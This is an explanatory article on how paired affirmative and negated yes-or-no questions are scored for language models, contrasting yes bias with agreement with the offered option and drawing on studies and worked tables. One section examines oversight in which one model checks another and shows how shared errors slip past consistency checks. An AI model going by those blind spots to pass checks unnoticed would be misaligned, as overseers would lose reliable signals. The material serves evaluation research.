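# Scoring paired affirmative and negated questions: agreement with the offered option and corrections for chance

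## Paired questions, offered options and how they are scored

Many tests of language models consist of yes-or-no questions, which name a possible answer and ask the model to accept or reject it. A model that always says "yes", or that agrees with whatever answer the question names, will get some right without knowing anything. Test designers have responded by asking the same question in two opposed forms and giving credit only when both answers are right, or at least consistent with each other. Some also adjust the score for guessing. Whether these remedies work depends on the model's habit and on which score the tester reports.

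Take one fact, that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and one common mistake, that Sydney is. Together they give four questions.

| Offered option | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | yes |
| Canberra (correct) | Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | no |
| Sydney (incorrect) | Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia? | no |
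| Sydney (incorrect) | Is it false that Sydney is the capital of Australia? | yes |

The city in the question is the offered option. A model accepts it by saying "yes" to the affirmative question or "no" to the negated one, so a tester cannot tell from the word "yes" alone whether the model has accepted the option. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses this design in a test of 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". Each question asks either whether a conclusion follows from the premises or whether it fails to follow. A valid conclusion corresponds to Canberra and an invalid one to Sydney, and the right answers follow the same pattern as in the table.

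### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose a model answers "yes" to both Canberra questions, "yes" to the affirmative Sydney question and "no" to the negated one. Only the first of its four answers is right, so its item accuracy, the share of single questions answered correctly, is 25%. A pair consists of the affirmative and the negated question about the same offered option. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs with two correct answers, is 0%. Consistency is the share of pairs whose two answers are logically compatible, right or wrong. It is 50% here, because the Canberra answers contradict each other but the Sydney answers both imply that Sydney is the capital.

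The offer base rate is the share of questions in which the offered option is correct. It is a property of the test, not the model, and in this example it is one half.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the general bookkeeping. Let R be the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. Then:

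- item accuracy = R + U/2
- pair accuracy = R
- consistency = R + D

Their pairs are paraphrases, which should get the same answer, while an affirmative question and its negation should get opposite answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Because R, D and U add up to one, any two of the scores determine the third. Pair accuracy, for instance, equals item accuracy minus half the share of inconsistent pairs. An item accuracy of 75% therefore allows a pair accuracy from 50% to 75% and a consistency from 50% to 100%. At a fixed item accuracy, pair accuracy and consistency rise together, because a more consistent model has more of its mistakes in the same pairs, so fewer pairs contain a mistake.

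The gaps between these measures can be large in practice. Jiang and Zhai gave models statements about who stands in front of whom in a row, then asked about the two people at the ends. With 1,024 names in the row, GPT-4.1's answers gave an item accuracy of 73.1%, a pair accuracy of 56.8% and a consistency of 67.3%. Nearly a third of its pairs contained one right and one wrong answer, and by subtraction about 10.5% contained two wrong ones. Over all row lengths, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B was consistent on 57.3% of pairs but right on both questions in only 33.2%. By subtraction, 24.1% of its pairs were consistent and wrong, or about two in five of its consistent pairs.

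A tester without an answer key would have counted all of those as successes. For this reason, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) treats consistency and correctness as separate axes and sorts answers into four groups. A check that only compares a model's answers with one another can detect inconsistent wrong answers, but it misses consistent ones, like those of the model that puts the capital in Sydney.

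### Why testers pair questions

A "yes" to the question whether Canberra is the capital could come from a model that knows the answer. It could equally come from a model with a yes bias, meaning a tendency to say "yes" whatever the question. One question cannot tell these apart. The negated question can, at least in this case: the model that knows the answer switches to "no", and the model with the habit says "yes" again. Over a whole test of such pairs, a model that always says "yes" gets exactly half of the questions right and none of the pairs. This holds for any offer base rate, because every pair contains one question that deserves a "yes" and one that deserves a "no". (A model that accepts the offered option in either wording, a habit with the name option adherence, also switches from "yes" to "no", and negation alone does not expose it.)

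Pairing matters even more for questions with no answer key, such as the twenty moral dilemmas that Huang (2026) put to ten models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes it. If it answers "yes" to both, neither answer reveals a verdict. Huang also points out that in a yes-or-no question the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's place in the printed list of options all coincide, so a single pair of questions cannot show which of them was responsible when an answer fails to flip.

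Benchmarks build their pairs in different ways, so "pair accuracy" does not always mean the same thing. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a test for models that read images, has two questions about each image, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". It reports accuracy per question and a stricter "accuracy+" that requires both answers to be right. *VLM2-Bench* (2025) derives one true-or-false question from the correct element of a scene and its partner from a distractor. In the Australian example, such a pair would ask about Canberra and Sydney in the same affirmative wording, with no negation. *HallusionBench* (2023) keeps the question fixed and varies the image, and its question-pair accuracy gives credit only if the model is right on every image. These paired scores all require several correct answers at once, but they rule out different answering habits,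 so comparing them requires knowing what changes between the two halves of a pair.

### True-false tests and surveys

Educational psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. By the early 1930s, several studies had found that students lean towards "true" on true-false tests, and Lee Cronbach worked out the consequences in papers published between 1941 and 1950. *Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test* (Knight, 1972), a doctoral thesis, summarises his papers. Cronbach used the term "response set" for a tendency that makes a person answer a question differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. The response set in true-false tests is acquiescence, the inclination to mark "true" more often than "false", especially when in doubt.

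Cronbach illustrated the effect with a ten-item test and two students who only guess. One marks five items "true" and the other marks seven. The possible scores depend on how many items are really true.

| | 5 true and 5 false items | 7 true and 3 false items |
|---|---|---|
| Student marks 5 items "true" | 0 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Student marks 7 items "true" | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |

If the marks fall at random, the average score is 5 in every cell except the last, where it is 5.8. The acquiescent student gains 0.8 points there because the habit of agreeing matches the test. A true item is an affirmative question with a correct offered option, so the share of true items is now called the offer base rate. On a balanced test, the habit doesn't raise the average score, but it narrows the range of scores.

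Cronbach also found that false items measured students more reliably than true ones. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* explains that acquiescence operates mainly when people lack knowledge, so it helps the ignorant on true items and hurts them on false ones. For example, if students who do not know the answer mark "true" 70% of the time (an invented figure), they will be right on 70% of true items and 30% of false items. Students who know the answer will be right on 100% of both, so the gap between the groups is 30 points on true items and 70 points on false ones.

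How much this mattered in real classrooms was open to dispute. Robert Ebel, who defended the true-false test, put blind guessing at only 3% to 8% of responses, which would leave few responses for acquiescence to affect. But Cronbach's new instructions, meant to remove the habit, failed, although he thought the instructions themselves were partly to blame. When Knight presented the same content as a choice between two statements, without the labels "true" and "false", the response set fell to nearly zero. This suggests that the habit depends more on the labels than on choosing between two options.

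Surveys of attitudes and personality have the same problem, usually without an answer key. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, separated a tendency to agree with items from a tendency to accept many different characteristics as true of oneself. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, report a sharper version of this distinction from 1971. A person with "agreement acquiescence" says yes to every statement, including "I am happy" and "I am not happy". A person with "acceptance acquiescence" says yes to "I am happy" and to other traits, but disagrees with any statement that denies a trait. These tendencies closely resemble yes bias and option adherence. Mixing reversed statements into a questionnaire reveals the person who agrees with everything, but not the person who accepts every trait, because that person's answers are consistent.

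Political scientists have more recently measured how far acquiescence inflates estimates of belief in conspiracy theories and rumours. In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions, randomly giving each respondent either the original wording or a reversed one. Agreeing with the original counted as belief and agreeing with the reversal as disbelief, so without acquiescence the two estimates of belief should differ only by sampling error. The original wording gave the higher estimate on 52 of the 53 questions. On whether the FBI director had told Congress about new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016, the estimates were 64% and 22%. The share who seemed to think that a little violence is sometimes needed to get votes counted correctly was 24% with one wording and 12% with the other. Paying respondents for correct answers did not remove the effect. Acquiescence distorts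 estimates of rare beliefs most, because when hardly anyone holds a view, it can account for much of the agreement.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five models leaned towards "no" in English, although language models learn from human text and might be expected to share people's tendency to agree.

### Revision questions and chance

A test can also offer an option without asking for a "yes" or a "no". A revision question shows the model an answer, either its own earlier one or one planted by the tester, and asks whether to keep or change it: "The answer given was Sydney. Do you want to keep it or revise it?" The shown answer is the offered option, and keeping it counts as accepting it. The keep rate is the share of shown answers that the model leaves unchanged. Like a single "yes", a high keep rate is ambiguous, because it may reflect confidence in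 good answers or a tendency to leave any answer unchanged.

Raw scores in both formats therefore need a baseline for comparison. Correcting for chance means restating a score relative to its chance baseline, which is the score that a stated strategy using no knowledge would be expected to get on the same questions. The baseline depends a good deal on the strategy. For random answers, Fu and colleagues give baselines of 50% per question and 25% for getting both questions about an image right. A model that always says "yes" would also get 50% of their questions right, but it would never get both questions about an image right.

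## How agreeing with the offered option passes a consistency check

Yes bias and option adherence are easy to confuse because both make a model say "yes" when asked whether it is true that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When asked whether it is true that Sydney is not the capital, a model with yes bias says "yes" again, which contradicts its first answer. A model with option adherence says "no", which is wrong but consistent with its first answer, so checking for contradictions won't detect the error.

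### A hundred pairs

Suppose a test has 100 such pairs, or 200 questions, and the offered option is correct in 50 of the pairs. The table gives the scores of five strategies that use no knowledge, calculated from the definitions. The scores for coin flips are expected values.

| Strategy | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always say "no" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
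| Flip a coin for each question | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Accept every offer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reject every offer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Coin flips produce four equally likely results for a pair: both answers right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. The answers are compatible when both are right or both are wrong, which is half the time. The model that accepts every offer is right twice in each of the 50 pairs with a correct offer and wrong twice in each of the others, so it never contradicts itself. The model that rejects every offer does the reverse. It answers "no" and then "yes" about both cities, which is wrong both times for Canberra and right both times for Sydney. Both models are perfectly consistent, so a consistency score can't distinguish between them.

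Item accuracy is 0.50 in every row, so a tester who looked only at single questions would correctly conclude that none of these models had shown any knowledge. Pair accuracy is meant to be stricter, but accepting every offer scores twice as high on it as flipping coins. Testers often use coin flips as their chance baseline. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calculates this baseline by multiplying the chances of guessing each question in a group correctly, which gives 0.25 for two yes-or-no questions. On a pair made by negation, option adherence beats that baseline by 25 points without any knowledge.

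Their own benchmark, which tests models that route requests and check outputs, mostly avoids the problem. It usually keeps the question fixed and changes one detail of the case, such as a shipping fee that raises a total price from one cent below a limit to one cent above it. A model that always agrees answers "yes" to both versions and gets one wrong, so its pair accuracy on these pairs is zero.

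A model can also have low pair accuracy even when it can often tell the two cases apart. On 2,400 of these pairs, the model Clef 27B answered both questions correctly 25.0% of the time, the rate expected by chance. But in 78.6% of the pairs, it gave "yes" a higher probability in the case where "yes" was correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. The two probabilities often fell on the same side of 0.5, so the model gave the same answer to both cases even though it had ranked them correctly.

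### When most offers are correct

If the offered option is instead correct in 80 of the 100 pairs, the scores for constant answers and coin flips stay the same. Accepting every offer then gives an item accuracy and a pair accuracy of 0.80, while rejecting every offer gives 0.20 for both. Consistency is 1.00 in either case.

Another model might know the answer in 60 pairs and, in each of the other 40, decide at random whether to accept or reject the offered option, then keep that decision in both wordings. On average it would guess 20 of those 40 pairs correctly, so it would also have an item accuracy of 0.80, a pair accuracy of 0.80 and a consistency of 1.00. A tester with only these three scores could not distinguish a model that knows 60% of the answers from one that knows none.

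If a share b of the offers is correct, a model that accepts all of them gets a pair accuracy of b. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses consistently on the rest gets k + (1 − k)/2. The two scores are equal when k = 2b − 1. So when 50% of the offers are correct, a model that accepts everything scores the same as one that knows none of the answers, and when 90% are correct, it scores the same as one that knows 80% of them.

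Some tests are unbalanced, such as that of Hasan and colleagues, which uses ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. If each pattern supplied the same number of questions, about 77% of the offered conclusions would be correct, and a model that accepted them all would appear to know about 54% of the answers. To guard against yes bias, their headline score, the "competence floor", is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always says "yes" scores 100% and 0%, so its competence floor is zero whatever the mix of questions. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded the random baseline.

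Option adherence passes this check. If, as before, the patterns have equal weight and each conclusion appears equally often in both wordings, 77% of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" are affirmative questions about valid conclusions. A model that accepts every offered conclusion answers these correctly and gets the rest, which are negated questions about invalid conclusions, wrong. The questions whose correct answer is "no" split in the same proportions, so the model's competence floor would be 0.77. Nothing suggests that the nine successful models worked this way, but the score alone could not rule it out. Reporting accuracy separately for valid and invalid patterns could reveal this behavior, since such a model would score 100% on the valid patterns and 0% on the invalid ones.

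### Habits mixed with knowledge

Real models can answer some questions correctly, and a response habit may affect only the rest, much as acquiescence may in people. *A New Model for Acquiescence* (Plieninger and Heck, 2018) uses a related idea in a statistical model of questionnaire responses. With some probability, a respondent agrees regardless of what the item says, and otherwise answers according to the trait the item measures. This model describes yes bias but has no branch for people who accept every trait and deny its negation.

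The same kind of mixture shows how much the habit matters in a paired test. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 pairs and falls back on a habit for the other 40. Half the offered options are correct, both in the full set and in those 40 pairs.

| Habit on the 40 unknown pairs | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flip a coin for each question | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
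| Accept the offer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All three models know the same amount, yet their pair accuracies differ by up to 20 points and their consistencies by up to 40. Only the model with the yes bias has a pair accuracy equal to what it knows. If 80% of the offers were correct, among the unknown pairs as well, the model that accepts them would reach a pair accuracy of 0.92 and the other two would stay where they are. A rise in pair accuracy from one model to the next could therefore come from a change of habit alone. (Later sections take up the formulas that correct these scores for chance.)

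There is evidence that the two habits can occur separately. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight models short moral stories in six languages. They asked, for example, whether what a character did was wrong, then whether it was right. When the models had to answer "yes" or "no", they leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The researchers measured this lean by taking the share of acts a model judged wrong when the question used "wrong", subtracting the share it judged wrong when the question used "right", and halving the result. The average was −0.11.

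In another condition the models chose between two letters, each standing for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did", so they did not have to say "yes" or "no". They leaned towards the statement containing the term named in the question, again in all 48 combinations, by 0.08 on average. A single tendency to agree could not produce both this slight lean and the same models' slight lean against the named term when rejecting it meant saying "no".

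Both effects are small, though, and the bias towards the named term nearly disappeared when the question was negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). These models were far from agreeing with every offered option in either wording. The strategies in the tables are extreme cases, used to work out what a score would miss.

### Compatible answers and identical answers

Some testers measure consistency more simply, by counting how often the model gives the same answer twice. That works for paraphrases, but a question and its negation should get opposite answers, so matching answers there are a sign of inconsistency.

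*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites a failure in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Those two answers would have passed a same-answer rule.

The albatross answers could come from a yes bias or from overlooking the word "not". Offering an incorrect option would help to distinguish the two. If the questions are whether an albatross is a mineral and whether it is not a mineral, a model with a yes bias answers "yes" to both, while a model that overlooks the negation answers "no" to both.

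A model that answers every affirmative question correctly but ignores negation gets every negated question wrong. Its item accuracy is 0.50, its pair accuracy is 0 and its consistency is 0. A model that always says "yes", regardless of the facts, gets the same scores. The same-answer rule would give both models a perfect 1.00, and would give 0 to a model that answered every question correctly.

Researchers noticed early that language models handle negation badly. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) cites two studies from 2020 in which models tended to generate both facts and their negations. The problem persists in much newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became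 "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the eight models they tested had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

These open questions offer no option for a model to accept, but a same-answer rule would still count "Madrid" followed by "Madrid" as a success. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, so under that rule they would score best on negated questions about the facts they were surest of.

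The consistency expected by chance also depends on the number of wordings. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was consistent on 84% of conditional fallacies and 86% of problems in propositional logic, but on only 50% of problems with nested negation. If a problem has n wordings and all the answers must be compatible, coin flips succeed with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is 50% for two wordings, 25% for three and 12.5% for four. The 50% score might therefore be no better than chance or well above it, depending on the number of wordings per problem.

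### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* how a tester can detect errors without an answer key. If the correct answers to a set of questions must satisfy a known relation, a model whose answers violate it has at least one answer wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the tester does not know which.

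Exactly one of an affirmative claim and its negation is true, so a model that accepts both or rejects both has made exactly one error. The share of inconsistent pairs therefore sets an upper limit on the other scores. If 30% of pairs are inconsistent, pair accuracy can't exceed 70% and item accuracy can't exceed 85%.

A consistent pair contains either no errors or two, so a model with a consistency of 1.00 could have a pair accuracy anywhere from 0 to 1. Fluri and his co-authors openly accept this limit. They prefer checks in which every violation is a real error, even though such checks miss many errors.

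The limit becomes more serious when developers train a model to be consistent. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) describes a consistency reward for spatial reasoning. The developers collect several answers to each of two questions that should get opposite answers, pair answers across the two questions, and reward the pairs that disagree. If the pairing is random, a model that answers "true" or "false" at random earns half the maximum reward.

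The paper removes most of the benefit of guessing by choosing the matching that produces the fewest successes. The reward then equals the difference between the shares of "true" answers to the two questions. For random answers, it averages about 1/√(πK) with K answers per question, or 0.20 for eight answers and 0.10 for 32. But when the second question negates the first, a model that always agrees with the offered option answers "true" every time to one question and "false" every time to the other. Every possible match then succeeds, so the model earns the full reward.

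### The consistency floor

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) extend the argument to two models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They study oversight in which one model checks another and people treat agreement between the two as a sign that the answer is right. They measure failure by false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. Calculating this share requires an answer key, so they look for a lower bound on it that can be calculated without one.

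They pair each claim with a complement, chosen so that exactly one of the two is true, and show each model the two claims separately. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is the smaller of 61 and 72 and that it is the larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs in which this happens is the consistency floor (a different quantity from the competence floor of Hasan and colleagues), and the rate of false agreement can't be lower. A model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which they call a flip. In their illustration, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten they both accept the true claim as well, so the floor is 6%. The other four are flips by both models, which a consistency check can't distinguish from agreement on the true claim.

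Option adherence produces a flip when the complement is a negation and the offer is wrong. Two models that accepted every offer in the 100 Australian-style pairs, half of which have correct offers, would share 50 false claims, and the floor would be zero. If both models always said "yes" instead, they would share 100 false claims, and the floor would include all of them. The floor excludes pairs in which a model rejects both claims, where the model also makes an error but doesn't accept a false claim.

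The complements were built mechanically, without an answer key. Geometry of Truth, a collection of simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, already supplies opposing statements. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, one claim gives the answer "yes" and the other "no". For RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another, one claim asserts that it does and the other that it does not. For IMDB, one claim calls a film review positive and the other negative. TruthfulQA was left out because pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one would have required an answer key, and because two such answers are not logical complements.

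They tested 15 open-weight models in two ways. They read the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true, and they trained a probe, a simple classifier that sorts claims into true and false from the model's internal activations. The table breaks down the false agreements. The first figure in each cell is the share in which both models accepted both claims, and these cases count toward the floor. The second is the share in which both flipped. In the remaining cases, one model accepted both claims and the other flipped.

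| What the researchers read | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 98% / 0% | 74% / 5% | 71% / 4% | 85% / 1% |
| Text answers, yes bias removed | 78% / 1% | 33% / 29% | 30% / 27% | 45% / 17% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 77% / 1% | 5% / 73% | 21% / 47% | 34% / 26% |

The floor seems to work very well on the raw text answers, but largely because many models had a strong yes bias and accepted both claims. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for a "yes" until each model accepted only as many claims as its probe did. Outside Geometry of Truth, the share of false agreement that the floor counts fell to between 30% and 45%. The third row uses probes that had seen both claims of each pair in training, which encouraged consistent answers. On BoolQ, nearly three quarters of their shared errors were flips. As a model or probe becomes more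 consistent, a contradiction check finds a smaller share of its remaining errors.

The authors show that even with more data of the same kind, nobody can estimate the rate of shared flips without an answer key or some further assumption about which claims are true. If the key were reversed for any pair in which both models accept the same claim and reject the other, their agreement on the truth would become a shared flip, but their answers would stay the same. The answers only establish a range for the rate, from the consistency floor up to the rate at which both models accept a common claim. For text answers, the median of that upper limit was 71% to 94%, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was 2% to 33%.

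The paper also shows that a training method called contrast-consistent search can produce something close to option adherence. The method trains a probe without an answer key. The probe scores two versions of each claim, one followed by "Yes" and one by "No", and training pushes the two scores to add up to 1 and to lie near 0 or 1. A probe can meet both conditions by accepting every claim, scoring every "Yes" version near 1 and every "No" version near 0. Its scores are then consistent but carry no information about which claims are true. This solution had a training loss of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for probes that tracked the truth, so choosing the probe with the lowest loss would have selected a useless one. The paper avoided this by centring the activations for the two versions separately and discarding probes whose scores hardly varied between claims.

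A contradiction check can miss option adherence when a claim and its complement concern the same option. If one claim offers "positive" and the other "negative", a model that accepts every offer accepts both and contradicts itself. But "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and its negation both concern Russia, so a model that accepts "Russia" each time stays consistent. Geometry of Truth is the only one of the four datasets whose complements are classed as logical negations. Shared flips made up at most 1% of false agreement in its text answers, which is little sign of models jointly accepting wrong offers. However, its statements are simple, and the median rate of false agreement on them was only about 2%.

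## How language models lean when asked yes-or-no questions

Researchers have tested well over a hundred models for a lean towards "yes" or "no", and the results conflict. Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. To separate yes bias from option adherence, a test needs some questions where accepting the option means saying "no", or a way of answering that uses neither "yes" nor "no".

### Agreeing and disagreeing with the same label

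Braun included questions of the first kind. The study worded each of 7,595 questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid, in five ways and gave the resulting 37,975 variations, in English, German and Polish, to five models. A neutral wording asked the model to choose between two labels ("valid" or "void"). The other four named only the first label and asked for a "yes" or a "no": is the clause valid, do you agree that it is, don't you agree that it is, and do you disagree that it is.

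In English, the plain yes-or-no question produced 31% to 203% more answers rejecting the first label than the neutral wording did, depending on the model. "No" also appeared to become more common in four of the five models when the question used "disagree", although "no" accepts the label there. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whichever answer it conveys.

The figures for "disagree" don't support this. They compare the number of "no" answers, which accept the first label, with the number of neutral answers that chose the second label. In all five models, "no" was 31% to 85% less common than neutral answers that chose the first label.

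A simpler check, which doesn't require neutral wording, is the share of "yes" answers across the "agree" and "disagree" questions together. A model without a yes bias says "yes" half the time. These shares are calculated from the published English counts.

| Model | Chose first label, neutral wording | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | "Yes" over both | Accepted the label over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
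| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 63% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 60% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 64% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 65% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 49% | 43% |

On this pair of questions, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o was almost even. The same calculation gives 43% to 67% for German and 53% to 81% for Polish. Some models also tended to reject the label. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it in only 23% of its answers, although about half of the labels were correct in the four tasks that supplied most of the English questions.

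The neutral wording was a poor baseline in any case. Llama 3.1 8B chose "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses about liability, when only half of them set a cap. Asked directly whether the clause set one, it said "yes" 456 times, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. Here the shift towards "no" was mostly a recovery from a bad habit under the neutral wording. (The first label also came first in the list, and a later section covers answer order.)

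### Sixteen models and a correction

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Half were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions. One set of 2,100 questions, adapted from the COMPS dataset, asked about everyday properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. Another 2,056 questions, from the EWoK dataset, first described a situation, such as Chao making Yan's job easier, and then asked about it, in this case whether Chao is helping Yan. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions in each set. The researchers measured the lean as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions, which gives a score from −1 to +1.

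With no examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS, but three of them leaned towards "no" on EWoK. Adding two worked examples shifted the MPT models from "yes" to "no" on COMPS. These figures can't distinguish yes bias from option adherence, because every question affirms its option.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to remove the lean by adjusting the log probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no". Their "generic" correction subtracts the values the model gives when it sees no question at all, only a marker for the start of a text. Their "specific" correction uses the questions themselves. It takes the average gap between the two log probabilities on 80% of the questions:

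c = ½ × average of [log p(yes) − log p(no)]

It then lowers "yes" by c and raises "no" by c on the remaining 20%, and repeats this until it has corrected every question. The model then answers "yes" only when it favours "yes" more than it does on average. The paper's text reverses these signs, which would double the average gap instead of removing it. The correction needs no answer key, but it relies on "yes" being right about half the time.

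The table shows the relative change in the average lean and in accuracy. A change of −100% removes the lean, and a larger decrease reverses it.

| Prompt and dataset | Generic: lean | Generic: accuracy | Specific: lean | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, COMPS | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| No examples, EWoK | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| Two examples, COMPS | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
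| Two examples, EWoK | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The specific correction nearly eliminated the lean each time and made the models slightly more accurate. The generic correction was unreliable, and in the last row it reversed the lean without much changing its size. A model's preference before it reads a question is evidently a poor predictor of its lean on a particular dataset.

### AI judges asked a criterion and its negation

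Developers often use one model to judge another's output. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 such judges two opposite questions about each item, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. The items covered four tasks, with 1,000 each for truthfulness, toxicity and grammar, and 300 for whether a response gave real help towards a forbidden goal.

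The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge gave the same answer twice. They measured the lean as the overall share of "yes" answers minus one half. Pairs with one "yes" and one "no" cancel out of this measure, which leaves a simple formula:

lean = ½ × (share of pairs answered "yes" twice − share answered "no" twice)

This measures only yes bias, and option adherence can't distort it. The study doesn't show how much option adherence the judges had, because it doesn't report their accuracy separately for correct and incorrect offers.

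The formula also allows a rough reconstruction of the contradictions, weighting the four tasks by size.

| Judge | Lean, in points | "Yes" twice | "No" twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.2 | 32% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.4 | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −18.2 | 11% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | −1.4 | 1% | 4% |

Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on nearly two thirds of the pairs but had almost no lean, because it answered "yes" to both questions about as often as it answered "no" to both. All four Llama judges leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI judges towards "no", but only Qwen 2.5 3B leaned by more than four points. Random variation between runs does not fully explain the contradictions. GPT-5-mini's answers disagreed on 0.8% of items when it received the same prompt three times, compared with an average of 5.7% when the wording changed.

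GPT-5 sometimes gave opposite reasons for its contradictory answers. For a response about a violent video game, it answered "yes" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, citing specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, on the grounds that the description was generic.

### Repeating an answer under negation

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, looked at models that answer a question correctly and then give the same answer to its negation. They call this negation blindness and measure it with the BLD score:

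BLD = (questions answered correctly in the affirmative form, with the same answer repeated under negation) ÷ (all questions)

A lower BLD score is meant to be better. The questions came from TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with supporting texts. In the yes-or-no format, "Is Beijing the capital of China?" became "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", where "{not Beijing}" stands for anything other than Beijing. The right answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and a model that says "yes" to both adds to its BLD score.

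The BLD score's denominator includes questions the model got wrong in the affirmative form. The model has no correct answer to repeat on those questions, so its score can't exceed its affirmative accuracy. Suppose one model knows 30% of the answers and ignores every negation, while another knows 90% and ignores half of the negations. Their BLD scores are 30% and 45%, and lower is better, so the first model looks better. Dividing each score by affirmative accuracy gives 100% and 50%, which puts them in the right order. In the yes-or-no format, a model that always says "no" would get a perfect BLD score of zero.

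The same reversal occurs in the published yes-or-no results. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Affirmative right | Negated right | BLD | BLD ÷ affirmative right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 57.0% | 30.9% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 66.0% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 56.7% | 38.5% | 45.5% | 46.1% |
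| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.2% | 47.5% | 49.7% | 55.1% | 40.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo has the least negation blindness, but Mistral 7B repeats a smaller share of its correct answers and gets far more pairs right. Such comparisons can be more distorted when models differ more in knowledge. On open questions, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B look similar, with BLD scores of 46.1% and 42.7%, but these become 71% and 49% when calculated as a share of each model's correct affirmative answers.

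It may also affect their finding that BLD scores rise for more famous people and places. They attribute this to shortcuts learned from familiar facts, but models probably also answer more affirmative questions about famous subjects correctly, and that alone would raise the score. But training Qwen 2.5 7B to reason at length cut its BLD score on open questions from 46.9% to 17.4% while its affirmative accuracy hardly changed, so this improvement is real.

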